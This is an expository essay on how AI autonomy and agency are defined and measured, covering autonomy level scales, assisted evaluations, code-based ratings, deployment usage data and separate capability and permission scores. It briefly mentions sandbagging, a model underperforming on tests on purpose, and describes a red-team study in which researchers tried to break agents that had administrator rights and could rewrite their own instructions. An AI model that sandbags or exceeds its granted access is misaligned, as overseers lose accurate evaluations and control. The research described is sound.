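# Measuring Autonomy and Agency in Machine Learning Models

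## What autonomy means when it is said of a model

Autonomy generally means acting without outside direction, but the word covers several different properties when applied to an AI model. An engineer may call a system autonomous because nobody watches it work. A researcher who tests AI systems may mean that it can finish, without help, a job that would take a skilled person a day. A philosopher would usually want to know whether the system chose the job. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, defines an AI system partly by its design "to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

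A system can be highly autonomous in one of these senses and not at all in another, so a score for "autonomy" is hard to interpret without knowing which property the testers meant.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input (such as a passage of text) into an output (such as the words likely to come next). It is easy to confuse a model with the product built on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

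Developers train language models in stages. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about how texts continue but has not been trained for a particular role. Given a customer's complaint, it may write a polite reply or a second complaint, because both follow complaints on the internet.

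Post-training prepares the model for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, on what a program can check. This stage shapes much of what a model does when people leave it to work on its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. A developer who rewarded only finished work would presumably get a model that asks fewer questions.

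A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Some papers, including *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), call this software the harness. The scaffold first sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches some limit. A model that chooses actions in such a loop, using the results of earlier ones, is an agent.

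The same weights can behave very differently in two scaffolds. For example, one scaffold may stop for a person's approval before every command, while the other never does. So a claim about how autonomous a model is nearly always concerns the model and its scaffold together, even when only the model is mentioned.

### Capability, propensity and permission

Suppose that at seven in the evening, the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to keep the order system running until eight the next morning. The agent can read the server's logs, restart programs, edit the shop's code and send messages. At two in the morning, the connection to the payment company fails. Orders pile up, and eleven customers pay twice.

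When the owner comes back, nobody has refunded the eleven customers. The same outcome could have three different causes. The agent may have lacked the capability to work out who had paid twice. Capability is what a model can do when it is set up well and tries. Or the agent may have been able to work it out, but have a propensity to leave money matters to people. A propensity is what a model tends to do when several courses are open to it. Or the agent may have lacked permission, because the owner never gave it access to the payment account. Permission is what the people and software around a model allow it to do without asking.

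Telling these apart takes further tests. The owner could give the agent a copy of the payment account with pretend money in it and replay the night. If the agent issues the refunds, permission was the obstacle. If it doesn't, the owner could replay the night again with an explicit order to find and refund the double payments. Success would mean that the agent already had the ability but didn't tend to use it without being told. Failure would suggest that it lacks the ability but wouldn't prove it, since a better prompt or scaffold might have worked. Researchers use the term elicitation for prompting, scaffolding or further training meant to bring out what a model can do. A model may also perform below its capabilities on a test, which Bengio and colleagues list as sandbagging.

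In real deployments, a model's autonomy depends partly on what its users permit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Some of the increase may only reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Even so, experienced users give the agent more freedom than novices do, and its abilities can be the same in both cases.

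Most of the evidence about a model's autonomy comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark becomes less useful when it saturates, meaning that models do so well that the scores no longer separate them or bound their ability. Even a new benchmark can have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Tests of autonomy are vulnerable to this problem. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out that evaluators of agents rely mainly on capability benchmarks, although a developer can give a very capable agent very little autonomy. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) make a similar criticism of a leaderboard that runs agents through nine benchmarks. The tasks measure specific abilities, such as solving competitive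 programming problems, but not the traits that make something an agent.

### Five senses of autonomy

After reading the night's records, the shop owner might call the agent autonomous for any of five reasons.

Independence is the degree to which a system operates without human involvement. We can measure it by counting how many times a person approved, corrected or informed the agent during a run. If the log of a thirteen-hour run contains no such event, the agent was fully independent throughout. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* distinguishes only between autonomous agents, which act without human intervention, and semi-autonomous agents, which have a human in the loop. Human involvement varies by degree, though, and several authors have proposed scales of levels.

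Autonomy can mean the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an agent completes without help at a stated probability, usually 50%. Researchers call this length the agent's time horizon. Suppose the failed payment connection needs a repair that would take an experienced engineer six hours. If the agent makes the repair unaided on at least half of the nights when the owner stages the same failure, its time horizon for this sort of work is at least six hours. The agent's thirteen hours of running time don't count, because an agent can run all night watching a quiet server and do almost no work.

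To say that an agent did all it could is to make a claim about its goal-directedness, which is how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. The owner has to measure both what the agent can do and how much of that ability it uses on the task. For example, the agent might show in separate tests that it can read the logs, restart the queue of waiting orders and check that orders are flowing again. If on the night it restarts the queue but never checks the orders, it falls short in goal-directedness because it didn't use a skill it had. A weaker agent that used every skill it had would score higher on goal-directedness.

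Initiative, which many papers call proactivity, is acting on a need that nobody has stated. While reading the logs, the agent notices that the shop's security certificate expires at noon, four hours after its shift ends, and that browsers will then warn customers away. Renewing the certificate or leaving the owner a message about it would show initiative, because the instruction covered neither the certificate nor the afternoon, but the owner plainly wants the shop to work.

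Calling an agent autonomous can mean that it has a self-set goal, which is a goal that it chose and that no instruction supplied. The agent would show one if, with the orders running smoothly, it began to compile a history of the town's shops and kept returning to it, even though its instructions didn't lead there and the order system didn't benefit. Restarting the queue does not qualify, because it is a step towards the goal the owner gave, even though the owner never mentioned a queue. The certificate does not qualify either, because that need was the owner's. Chai and Railton (2025) write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

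Independence is roughly a matter of permission, long tasks a matter of capability, and the other senses of autonomy a matter of propensity. Feng and colleagues come close to this view of independence when they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", which makes it a decision for the developer. But independence also depends on propensity, because an agent with full permission may still stop every ten minutes to ask.

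### Where the senses come from

These questions predate language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed the young field of software agents. They reported that the question of what an agent is had already become an embarrassment to the field, and they feared that "agent" would become a noise word. In response, they proposed a "weak notion" of agency with four properties, including social ability (communicating with other agents), reactivity (responding in time to changes in the surroundings) and autonomy. Autonomy here is roughly independence, meaning that agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their own actions and internal state.

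The fourth property, pro-activeness, combines two of the five senses, since Wooldridge and Jennings explain it as the ability to "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative". The shop night shows that an agent can have one without the other. An agent that puts all its effort into the stalled queue and ignores the certificate is goal-directed without initiative. One that sends the owner nine thoughtful warnings and leaves the queue half repaired takes initiative but isn't goal-directed. Wooldridge and Jennings give a good example of initiative proper in a digital assistant that learns its user's conference paper has been accepted and starts looking into travel arrangements before anybody asks.

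They also describe a stronger notion of agency, common among AI researchers, which adds ideas usually reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, define autonomy differently. They count as an agent anything that takes in its surroundings through sensors and affects them through effectors, such as hands or motors, and they call it autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They give two examples of behaviour that lacks this autonomy. The first is a clock whose owner flies to Australia. A manufacturer who foresaw the trip could build in a mechanism that moves the hands by six hours on the right day, but the intelligence would belong to the manufacturer, not the clock. The second is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest and, if the ball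 is taken away on the way, still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. In a footnote they mention another usage, "not under the immediate control of a human", and call their own the stronger.

A later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, states that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge and not on its own percepts. In the order system, a script might restart the queue every hour because a programmer told it to, while an agent might restart it because the log shows a stall. Both may run all night without a human, so independence does not distinguish them. This criterion does, because only the agent acts on what it has perceived.

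The definition is hard to apply to language models, because their weights usually stay fixed while they work and almost everything they know comes from pre-training. That knowledge could count as the model's own experience or as something its builders put in. Russell and Norvig were thinking of agents that learn on the job, and their definition does not settle the question. What the agent reads during the night and adjusts to clearly counts as its own experience. The ability to adjust is less a separate sense of autonomy than a requirement for several of the five, since an agent that cannot notice its plan failing will neither finish long tasks nor make full use of its skills.

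The philosophical sense is much older. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the Greeks applied the concept mainly to self-governing city-states and rarely applied it explicitly to persons. Kant tied self-government to morality. According to the encyclopedia, he used "heteronomy" for obeying a law imposed from outside and "autonomy" for obeying a law one has imposed on oneself.

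Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, compares this with the engineers' usage and finds the latter "oddly weak". When engineers call a self-driving car autonomous, they assume that its purpose is fixed: to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. They mean only that the car can carry out that general instruction in concrete situations. For a philosopher, an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable purpose would not count as autonomous at all. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the two senses weak autonomy (choosing one's actions under goals set from outside) and strong autonomy (setting one's own goals and values). The distinction matters because, as Tollon notes in discussing earlier work by Johnson and Noorman, the moral sense of autonomy has traditionally grounded human responsibility, which the engineering sense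 was never meant to do.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) disagrees about what the strong sense should require. It holds that the origin of a goal does not matter, and that an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of the goal. An agent whose owner wrote its goals and can still revoke them is a delegate, however long it works alone, so the shop agent is no more autonomous at four in the morning than at seven in the evening. But if the owner closes the business, loses the password and forgets about the server, the agent becomes autonomous while still pursuing the goal it was given, repairing the order system of a shop that no longer exists. People have reason to worry about such a case, but it seems better to describe it as complete independence without any self-set goal. Calling the agent only "autonomous" would not make clear that it has no project of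 its own.

### Where autonomy and agency come apart

Many writers use "autonomy" and "agency" to mean the same thing. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which describes experiments on whom people regard as the cause of an outcome, treats the terms as almost interchangeable because autonomy was the only part of agency that varied between the scenarios. But the scenarios varied two aspects of autonomy together, freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals and means, so it is hard to attribute a difference in people's answers to either one.

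Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an intention can be any impetus for action, and autonomy as operating without the user. Their first example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has little agency because it can do so little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and processes thousands of sums unsupervised. Their second agent has many tools and asks for feedback to make sure its next actions are the best ones, so it has more agency and less autonomy. The shop owner can also change the two separately, by handing over the payment account, which increases agency, or by asking for a message before every restart, which reduces autonomy.

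Chai and Railton give a compatible account. They treat agency as a profile of capacities, each of which a system may have to a different degree. One of these capacities is autonomy, the ability to exercise the others without outside control or intervention.

### Four cases

The five senses are only worth separating if real things score differently on them. The table rates four.

| | Independence | Long tasks | Goal-directedness | Initiative | Self-set goals |
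|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | very high | none | complete, but trivial | none | none |
| Chess engine | high during a game | high, in chess only | high | none | none |
| Text predictor looped by a script | high | very low | low | none | none, whatever it writes |
| Skilled assistant who asks before every step | very low | high, with permission | high | can be high | possible, not needed |

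If autonomy means independence, a thermostat is more autonomous than any existing coding agent, because it runs for years without a human. One response is to narrow the definition. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* calls acting without human intervention "mere automation" and says autonomy also requires the ability to put together and choose among different courses of action. The other response is to accept the result and conclude that independence alone is not very impressive. This seems preferable, because independence then stays easy to count and ability can be measured separately.

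Usage data suggest the same thing. Anthropic had Claude rate about a million individual actions by agents on a ten-point scale, from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. Routine checks that a system was still healthy, which resemble the shop agent's work on a quiet night, averaged 8.0. The harder job of deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8. These ratings are Claude's estimates from limited context, and a person may have reviewed some of the work where Claude couldn't see it. But the higher average for health checks makes sense if people leave agents unattended on easy, harmless jobs.

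The thermostat's goal-directedness is odd too, because the thermostat has only one ability and always uses it. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss a similar puzzle about a light switch, which one can consistently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that somebody wants it. They quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's objection that this description "does not buy us anything", because everyone already understands the mechanism. Goal-directedness becomes informative once a system has abilities that it might fail to use.

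A chess engine searches millions of positions for a win, and it can play a whole game, which takes a human master hours. But that long horizon is specific to chess and doesn't show how well the engine would do with an order system. The engine also never proposes a game or considers whether its opponent would prefer a draw. Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy separates one engine from another. A program that looked up each move in a prepared table would have no autonomy in their view, while AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, learned by playing against itself and found moves that no designer had given it. Both programs have the same fixed goal, which neither of them chose.

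The text predictor is a base model, fresh from pre-training, and a script feeds its own output back to it, so it can run indefinitely without a person. If the script gave it the shop's server log and ran whatever it wrote, it might well write more log entries, including orders that no customer had placed, because log entries are usually followed by more log entries. Some of its text may state a goal ("I will rebuild this shop from scratch"), and this is the one cell of the table that could mislead a hasty observer. Stating a goal is weak evidence of having one, because the next page may be about something else. Stronger evidence would be later behaviour that keeps to the aim when the text could have gone anywhere.

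An assistant, human or machine, that asks before every step has the opposite scores to the thermostat. Its independence is close to zero, but it may have expert ability and show a lot of initiative. An assistant that says, "The certificate expires at noon. Shall I renew it?" is showing initiative while asking permission. It could even set a goal for itself and ask permission to pursue it.

The assistant's score on long tasks is the hard one to determine, because it depends on whether the owner's answers count as help. If the owner only ever types "yes", the assistant has done all the work, and withholding approval would only have shown that she lacked permission. Often, though, the person contributes something. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stops to consult its user, 11% of the stops were for approval or confirmation. In 35%, the agent offered a choice between approaches,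 and a user who picks one has made part of the plan.

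## Levels of independence from people and how they are assigned

People may contribute anything from a single typed "yes" to half of an agent's plan, so researchers usually describe its independence with a scale of levels. There are many such scales, and they often rate the same agent differently because one ranks the tasks the agent does and another ranks the rules for approving them.

### From undersea machines to language models

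The tradition of ranking automation by level began in 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines. The levels rank how a person and a computer share a decision. As quoted in VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*, the computer at level 3 "narrows the selection down to a few" options and leaves the choice to the person. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 9 it tells the person what it did only if it decides to, and at level 10 it is fully autonomous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the tradition from these ten levels through a later model by Parasuraman and colleagues to the levels of driving automation.

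The best-known scale today comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers and has six levels, from 0 to 5. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a level 3 car can do all of the driving under certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 no driver needs to intervene while the conditions hold, and at level 5 the car can drive under all conditions. A car's level therefore depends on both how much of the driving it does and when a person must be ready to take over.

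Robotics researchers have found such levels too coarse. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, object that two cars on the same level may drive very differently. They propose two numbers, a level for which abilities a robot has and a degree for how well it performs them. California's motor vehicle department tried to address the same problem by measuring how often the automated driving disengages, but a company can lower that rate by testing on easy roads in good weather. Gyagenda and Roth also report a trial of ten autonomy frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Only four could classify every aircraft, and only one did so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish an aircraft with unsupervised abilities from one that a person flew entirely by remote control.

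Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents in general, as one part of a four-part profile. Their levels run from A.0 to A.5 and mostly rank systems by the tasks they do. At A.1, a system does a single automated task. At A.3, it does most tasks but needs its principal, the person or system it works for, to settle critical questions. At A.4, it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, a Waymo self-driving car at A.4, and the Go program AlphaGo at A.3, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using tools. AlphaGo's rating is limited partly because people have to start and end its games. A person also has to order a Waymo, which is rated higher, so the ratings depend a good deal on which human contributions the rater counts.

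Other scales are based on roles. Morris and colleagues, who proposed levels of artificial general intelligence in 2023, added a scale for the AI's role, which Lassiter and Bent summarize as rising from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Feng and colleagues rank the user's role, from operator (L1) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (L5). The two scales use some of the same terms differently. In Morris's scale, a "consultant" is an AI that people call on when they want it (level 2), while in Feng's it is a person whom the agent calls on (L3).

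The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ranks systems by how much human approval their actions need. Lassiter and Bent reproduce its four levels. With no-action autonomy, the system only makes recommendations. With low-action autonomy, it acts after a person approves. With medium-action autonomy, it acts unless a person stops it. With high-action autonomy, it acts without human involvement.

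Some scales don't fit any of these types. The levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rise as users give less input and as developers write less of the code that determines what happens. By that standard, a script that runs every night exactly as its programmer wrote it is not very autonomous, even though it needs no user input. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) bases its levels on how much people intervene in research and warns that they don't measure intelligence or scientific merit. But the difference between its top two levels is partly about goals. At level 4 the system works within a domain that people have defined, while at level 5 it identifies important problems for itself, which is a step towards setting its own goals. Scales of independence can easily start to measure something else near the top, perhaps because "fully autonomous" sounds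 as if it should include every kind of autonomy.

### One agent on six scales

The table shows where the shop's order-system agent falls on each of the main scales. The agent restarts programs and edits code without asking, but it can't access the payment account.

| Scale | What it orders | Range | The order-system agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How a person and a computer share a decision | 1 to 10 | 9 for restarts |
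| Driving automation | Driving tasks done, and who must stand by | 0 to 5 | 4, by analogy |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The tasks done | A.0 to A.5 | A.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 0 to 5 | 4, "expert" |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L1 to L5 | L4, "approver" |
| OECD | The approval rule | No action to high action | Medium on paper, high at night |

Sheridan and Verplank's levels suit a single kind of action better than a whole agent. For example, an agent might restart a queue without asking and then decide for itself whether the owner needs to know, which puts it near the top of the scale for restarts. If the same agent can only suggest refunds, it is near the bottom for refunds.

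The disagreement between the driving levels and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version of them is odder. The agent matches level 4 for cars because nobody stands ready to take over at two in the morning. But refunds have to wait for the owner, and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version, leaving critical questions to the principal is characteristic of A.3. The disagreement depends on whether refunds are part of the job. If the job is only to keep orders flowing, the agent belongs at A.4.

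On Morris's scale, the agent is an expert because it drives the work and leaves the owner a subtask. Feng and colleagues' scale classifies the owner instead. She is an approver because the agent turns to her only when it meets an obstacle it can't get past, such as the locked payment account. At L5 on their scale, she could intervene only with an emergency off switch.

However, the owner was asleep. The OECD's medium level requires that a person be able to step in, and in principle she could have logged on and stopped the agent at any time. In practice, nobody would have stopped it before eight. It seems right to rate the deployment as high-action for those hours, since her right to intervene didn't protect the eleven customers while she slept.

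### Independence as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's level without changing its capabilities or surroundings. To show this, they imagine one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools (a web browser, code execution and a document editor). At every level, the user makes the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

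At L1, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At L2, the user and agent edit a plan together and divide the work. For example, the agent may read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3, the agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user which literature to examine more closely. The user can request changes but may not be able to make them directly. At L4, the agent chooses its own datasets and interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password or approval of the report's format. At L5, the agent delivers the finished report, and until then the user can only read the activity log or switch the agent off.

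The example does show that an agent with one set of capabilities can operate at several levels. A developer can make any agent less independent by adding a stop for approval. Removing the stops from a weak agent makes it independent, but it may then fail at most of what it attempts. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and they point out that a fairly weak agent can still work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Developers can therefore lower an agent's independence more easily than they can raise it, and how far they can raise it depends on the task.

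They also use the distinction to criticize AI companies' safety policies for often basing risk thresholds on whether a model can complete some task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money unaided, while an L4 agent needs a user to click "approve" once. A pass-or-fail test run without a user would rate the L4 agent as much safer, even though anyone willing to click could make it succeed too.

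### Assisted evaluation

If developers choose the level, somebody has to be able to check it. Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user (a person or another AI agent) can help the agent under test. The testers first set the pass rate, T, that counts as success. They run the agent on the tasks without help, and if it reaches T, they rate it L5. If it doesn't, they run it again with the kind of help that an L4 user gives, such as approvals and rejections. They increase the user's involvement by one level each round until the agent reaches T. The user logs every contribution, and the testers assign a level from the log of the successful round.

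In an invented example, the shop owner turns old incidents into 20 test tasks and sets T at 80%, so the agent has to pass 16.

The agent passes 11 of the 20 tasks (55%) on its own. In the next round, the owner only answers requests for approval and supplies missing passwords. The agent passes four more tasks, including one in which it had stopped before deleting some duplicate orders. That brings the total to 15 (75%), one fewer than the 16 required. In the third round, she also answers questions about her business, such as whether late orders should ship by the cheaper or the faster service. The agent passes three more tasks, for a total of 18 (90%), and is assigned L3. In the remaining two tasks, it keeps editing the wrong file, and she would have to do part of the work herself.

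The result depends heavily on T, and also on chance. If the owner had asked for 75%, the same runs would have given L4, and at 55% they would have given L5. With 20 tasks and a true pass rate of 75%, the standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 20, or about 10 percentage points, so a repeat of the second round could easily produce 13 or 17 passes. A serious evaluation would need many more tasks or several runs of each.

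The log can matter more than the round when assigning a level. If a developer makes a very able agent wait for approval before every command, the agent working alone will stop at the first step of each task and pass none. With a user who keeps typing "yes", it will pass all 20. The approval round is the L4 round, but needing approval before every action is characteristic of L1, and the evaluator needs the log to see how often the user had to approve.

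It is also unclear whether the procedure measures the involvement an agent requests or the minimum involvement it needs, because Feng and colleagues write of both. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the shop agent asked 14 questions in the third round, nine of them on tasks it had already passed alone. It would have requested much more help than it needed. Another agent might need help badly and never ask for it, which is worse. The log should therefore record each request and whether the answer changed the outcome.

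The minimum needed also depends on capability, which the levels were supposed to leave out. If the owner swaps in a stronger model and changes nothing else, the agent might pass 17 tasks alone and move from L3 to L5, even though the way it interacts with her hasn't been redesigned. The test is still useful, but its result describes one agent on one set of tasks and isn't a pure measure of the developer's choice.

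Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Giving the agent a new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

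### Reading the code instead of running the agent

Testing an agent by running it repeatedly costs money, and the agent may do damage during the test. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to avoid both problems by reading the scaffold's code. They worked with AutoGen, open-source software for building agents. Some of what they looked for is easy to find, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which has three values. With "always" the agent seeks input after every step, with "terminate" it continues until somebody gives the command to stop, and with "never" it doesn't wait for input.

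Agents are rated on five attributes, each as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in, concern its possible impact. The other three concern oversight: how the software orders the steps, when it consults a person, and whether people can see what the agent does. An agent that can only converse is rated low on actions, while one that can execute code is rated high, because code can do almost anything. An agent confined to a container (a sealed-off part of a computer) is rated lower on environment than one running directly on the machine.

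Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. In their agreed ratings, eight applications could execute arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user. The raters' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64, which they call substantial. Agreement was only 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions, because developers add their own tools, which are easy to miss or misjudge. The low agreement on actions matters because an agent's range of actions strongly affects how much harm it could cause.

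Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show behaviour that emerges only in a complex environment, or adjustments that the agent makes as a user responds. Even the human-input setting can mislead. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply, and an agent that talks to a person may be running a dozen sub-agents that don't. They also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and say that it might depend on what the approval is for.

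Feng and colleagues accept code reading as a low-effort first look but object that it leaves out the interaction between user and agent, which is what their levels describe. More generally, code reading can identify what an agent is permitted to do but not what it tends to do, since a model may stop to ask a question that the scaffold doesn't require. The method also covers more than independence, because two of its five attributes measure how much the agent can affect rather than how much people are involved.

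### How much independence people grant in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined how agents are used, rather than tests or code. The company's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents, supplied about a million actions that Claude rated for autonomy, but the researchers couldn't link these actions into sessions. Claude Code supplied whole sessions from a single product, so the researchers could time each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked something or was interrupted.

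Most turns were short, and the median of about 45 seconds hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

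Experienced users more often let Claude run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On the OECD's scale, that is a move from low-action to medium-action autonomy. The study found a similar pattern among customers' agents, where people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

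Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than they exercise. It gives three reasons. First, the longest turns grew smoothly, but they should have jumped with each new release if they depended only on the model's ability. Second, Anthropic's own staff intervened less and got better results. Third, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

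The comparison with METR is the weakest of these. METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. An agent could in principle do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the gap would then not be evidence of unused ability. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and disclaims in a footnote any attempt to reason across the two measures, but the main text still concludes that together they suggest a lag.

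The smooth growth is better evidence, though for the narrower claim that something besides the model was changing. That could be trust, as Anthropic suggests, or product improvements, or users bringing bigger projects. Because the figure describes one turn in a thousand, a fairly small group of heavy users could move it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Claude presumably didn't become less able in those weeks, so the measure also depends on who is using the product and for what.

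The staff figures have a simpler explanation. A better model, a better product or more practised users would all lead to fewer interventions and more success. Ability and independence would then rise together, but the figures would not show whether any ability went unused.

Agents sometimes pause because they need something from the user, not because people are holding them back. Of the stops that Claude Code initiated, 13% were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to get missing credentials or access. In those cases, running longer without supervision might only have taken the agent further in the wrong direction. The overhang is still plausible, particularly for users who approve every harmless command by default, but demonstrating it would take an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign approval settings on comparable tasks and see whether agents with fewer stops do as well. Assisted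 evaluation would also help, since it estimates the least involvement an agent needs, which researchers could compare with the involvement its users provide.

The numbers are also becoming outdated. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, so many users may now have the habits of the experienced minority.

### Scoring capability and permission separately

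The most serious complaint about level scales is that a single number combines what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. For example, a system at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.3 relies on its principal for critical decisions. It may be unable to make them, or its principal may have forbidden it to. Someone deciding whether to relax the rules would need to know which.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose two scores instead, one for capability and one for permission. Their scheme extends a review process that their employer, ExxonMobil, already uses for AI projects. Capability runs from C1, a model that gives results when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation by itself. Permission runs from A1 to A5. At A3, agents act under supervision, and their actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded. At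 A4, people set goals and limits but no longer approve individual steps. Reviewers rate capability first, and that rating caps the permission they can consider, so a C3 system can have at most A3. They then assess the risk and choose a lower permission level if it is unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company shouldn't deploy the system in that form.

Two deployed systems illustrate the scheme. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can trace a gap to its cause and start a repair job without further instructions, so it is rated C4, but the company runs it at A3 because a bad repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 and runs at A2, where it can only advise, because installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could also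 run the data system at A2, or return it there after a bad month, without reassessing what it can do. If a single level combined both ratings, tightening the rules would lower that level even though the system was no less able.

The separation works less well at the bottom of the scale. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a narrow scope, which seems right, but their cap rules this out. A thermostat is C1 at best, so its highest permitted level would be A1, at which a person invokes the system for each task. Yet thermostats run for years without anyone invoking them. The order of the permission levels is also a little strange, since an A1 agent may carry out a small task on command while an A2 agent may only give advice. The two cases show that reviewers in one company can use the scheme, but not that different reviewers would agree on the scores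 or that the scheme prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave consistency to future work.

Still, a case from outside the company suggests that the distinction is useful. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers spend two weeks interacting with, and trying to break, a group of agents that ran around the clock with their own email accounts and file storage. The paper places these agents at L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale (L0 to L5). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, such as sending an email or running a command. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, which the agents in the study couldn't do reliably.

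The agents' rating of level 2 of 5 may be falsely reassuring. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. These permissions would rank near the top of any scale, but the agents were rated low because they lacked the ability that makes such permissions tolerable. Separate scores for capability and permission would have made the mismatch obvious. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule that capability caps permission, the mismatch might also have justified removing some of their access.

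Even two scores would not have shown whether the agents started work unprompted. The software woke them every half hour by default and let them schedule their own tasks, so an agent could have written itself a to-do list and worked through it. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents rarely or never did so. The agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, and one, called Ash, did so even after being told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain some of this, but even after they were repaired, the researchers saw no self-directed work unless a person had explicitly asked for it.

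## Length and difficulty of tasks finished without help

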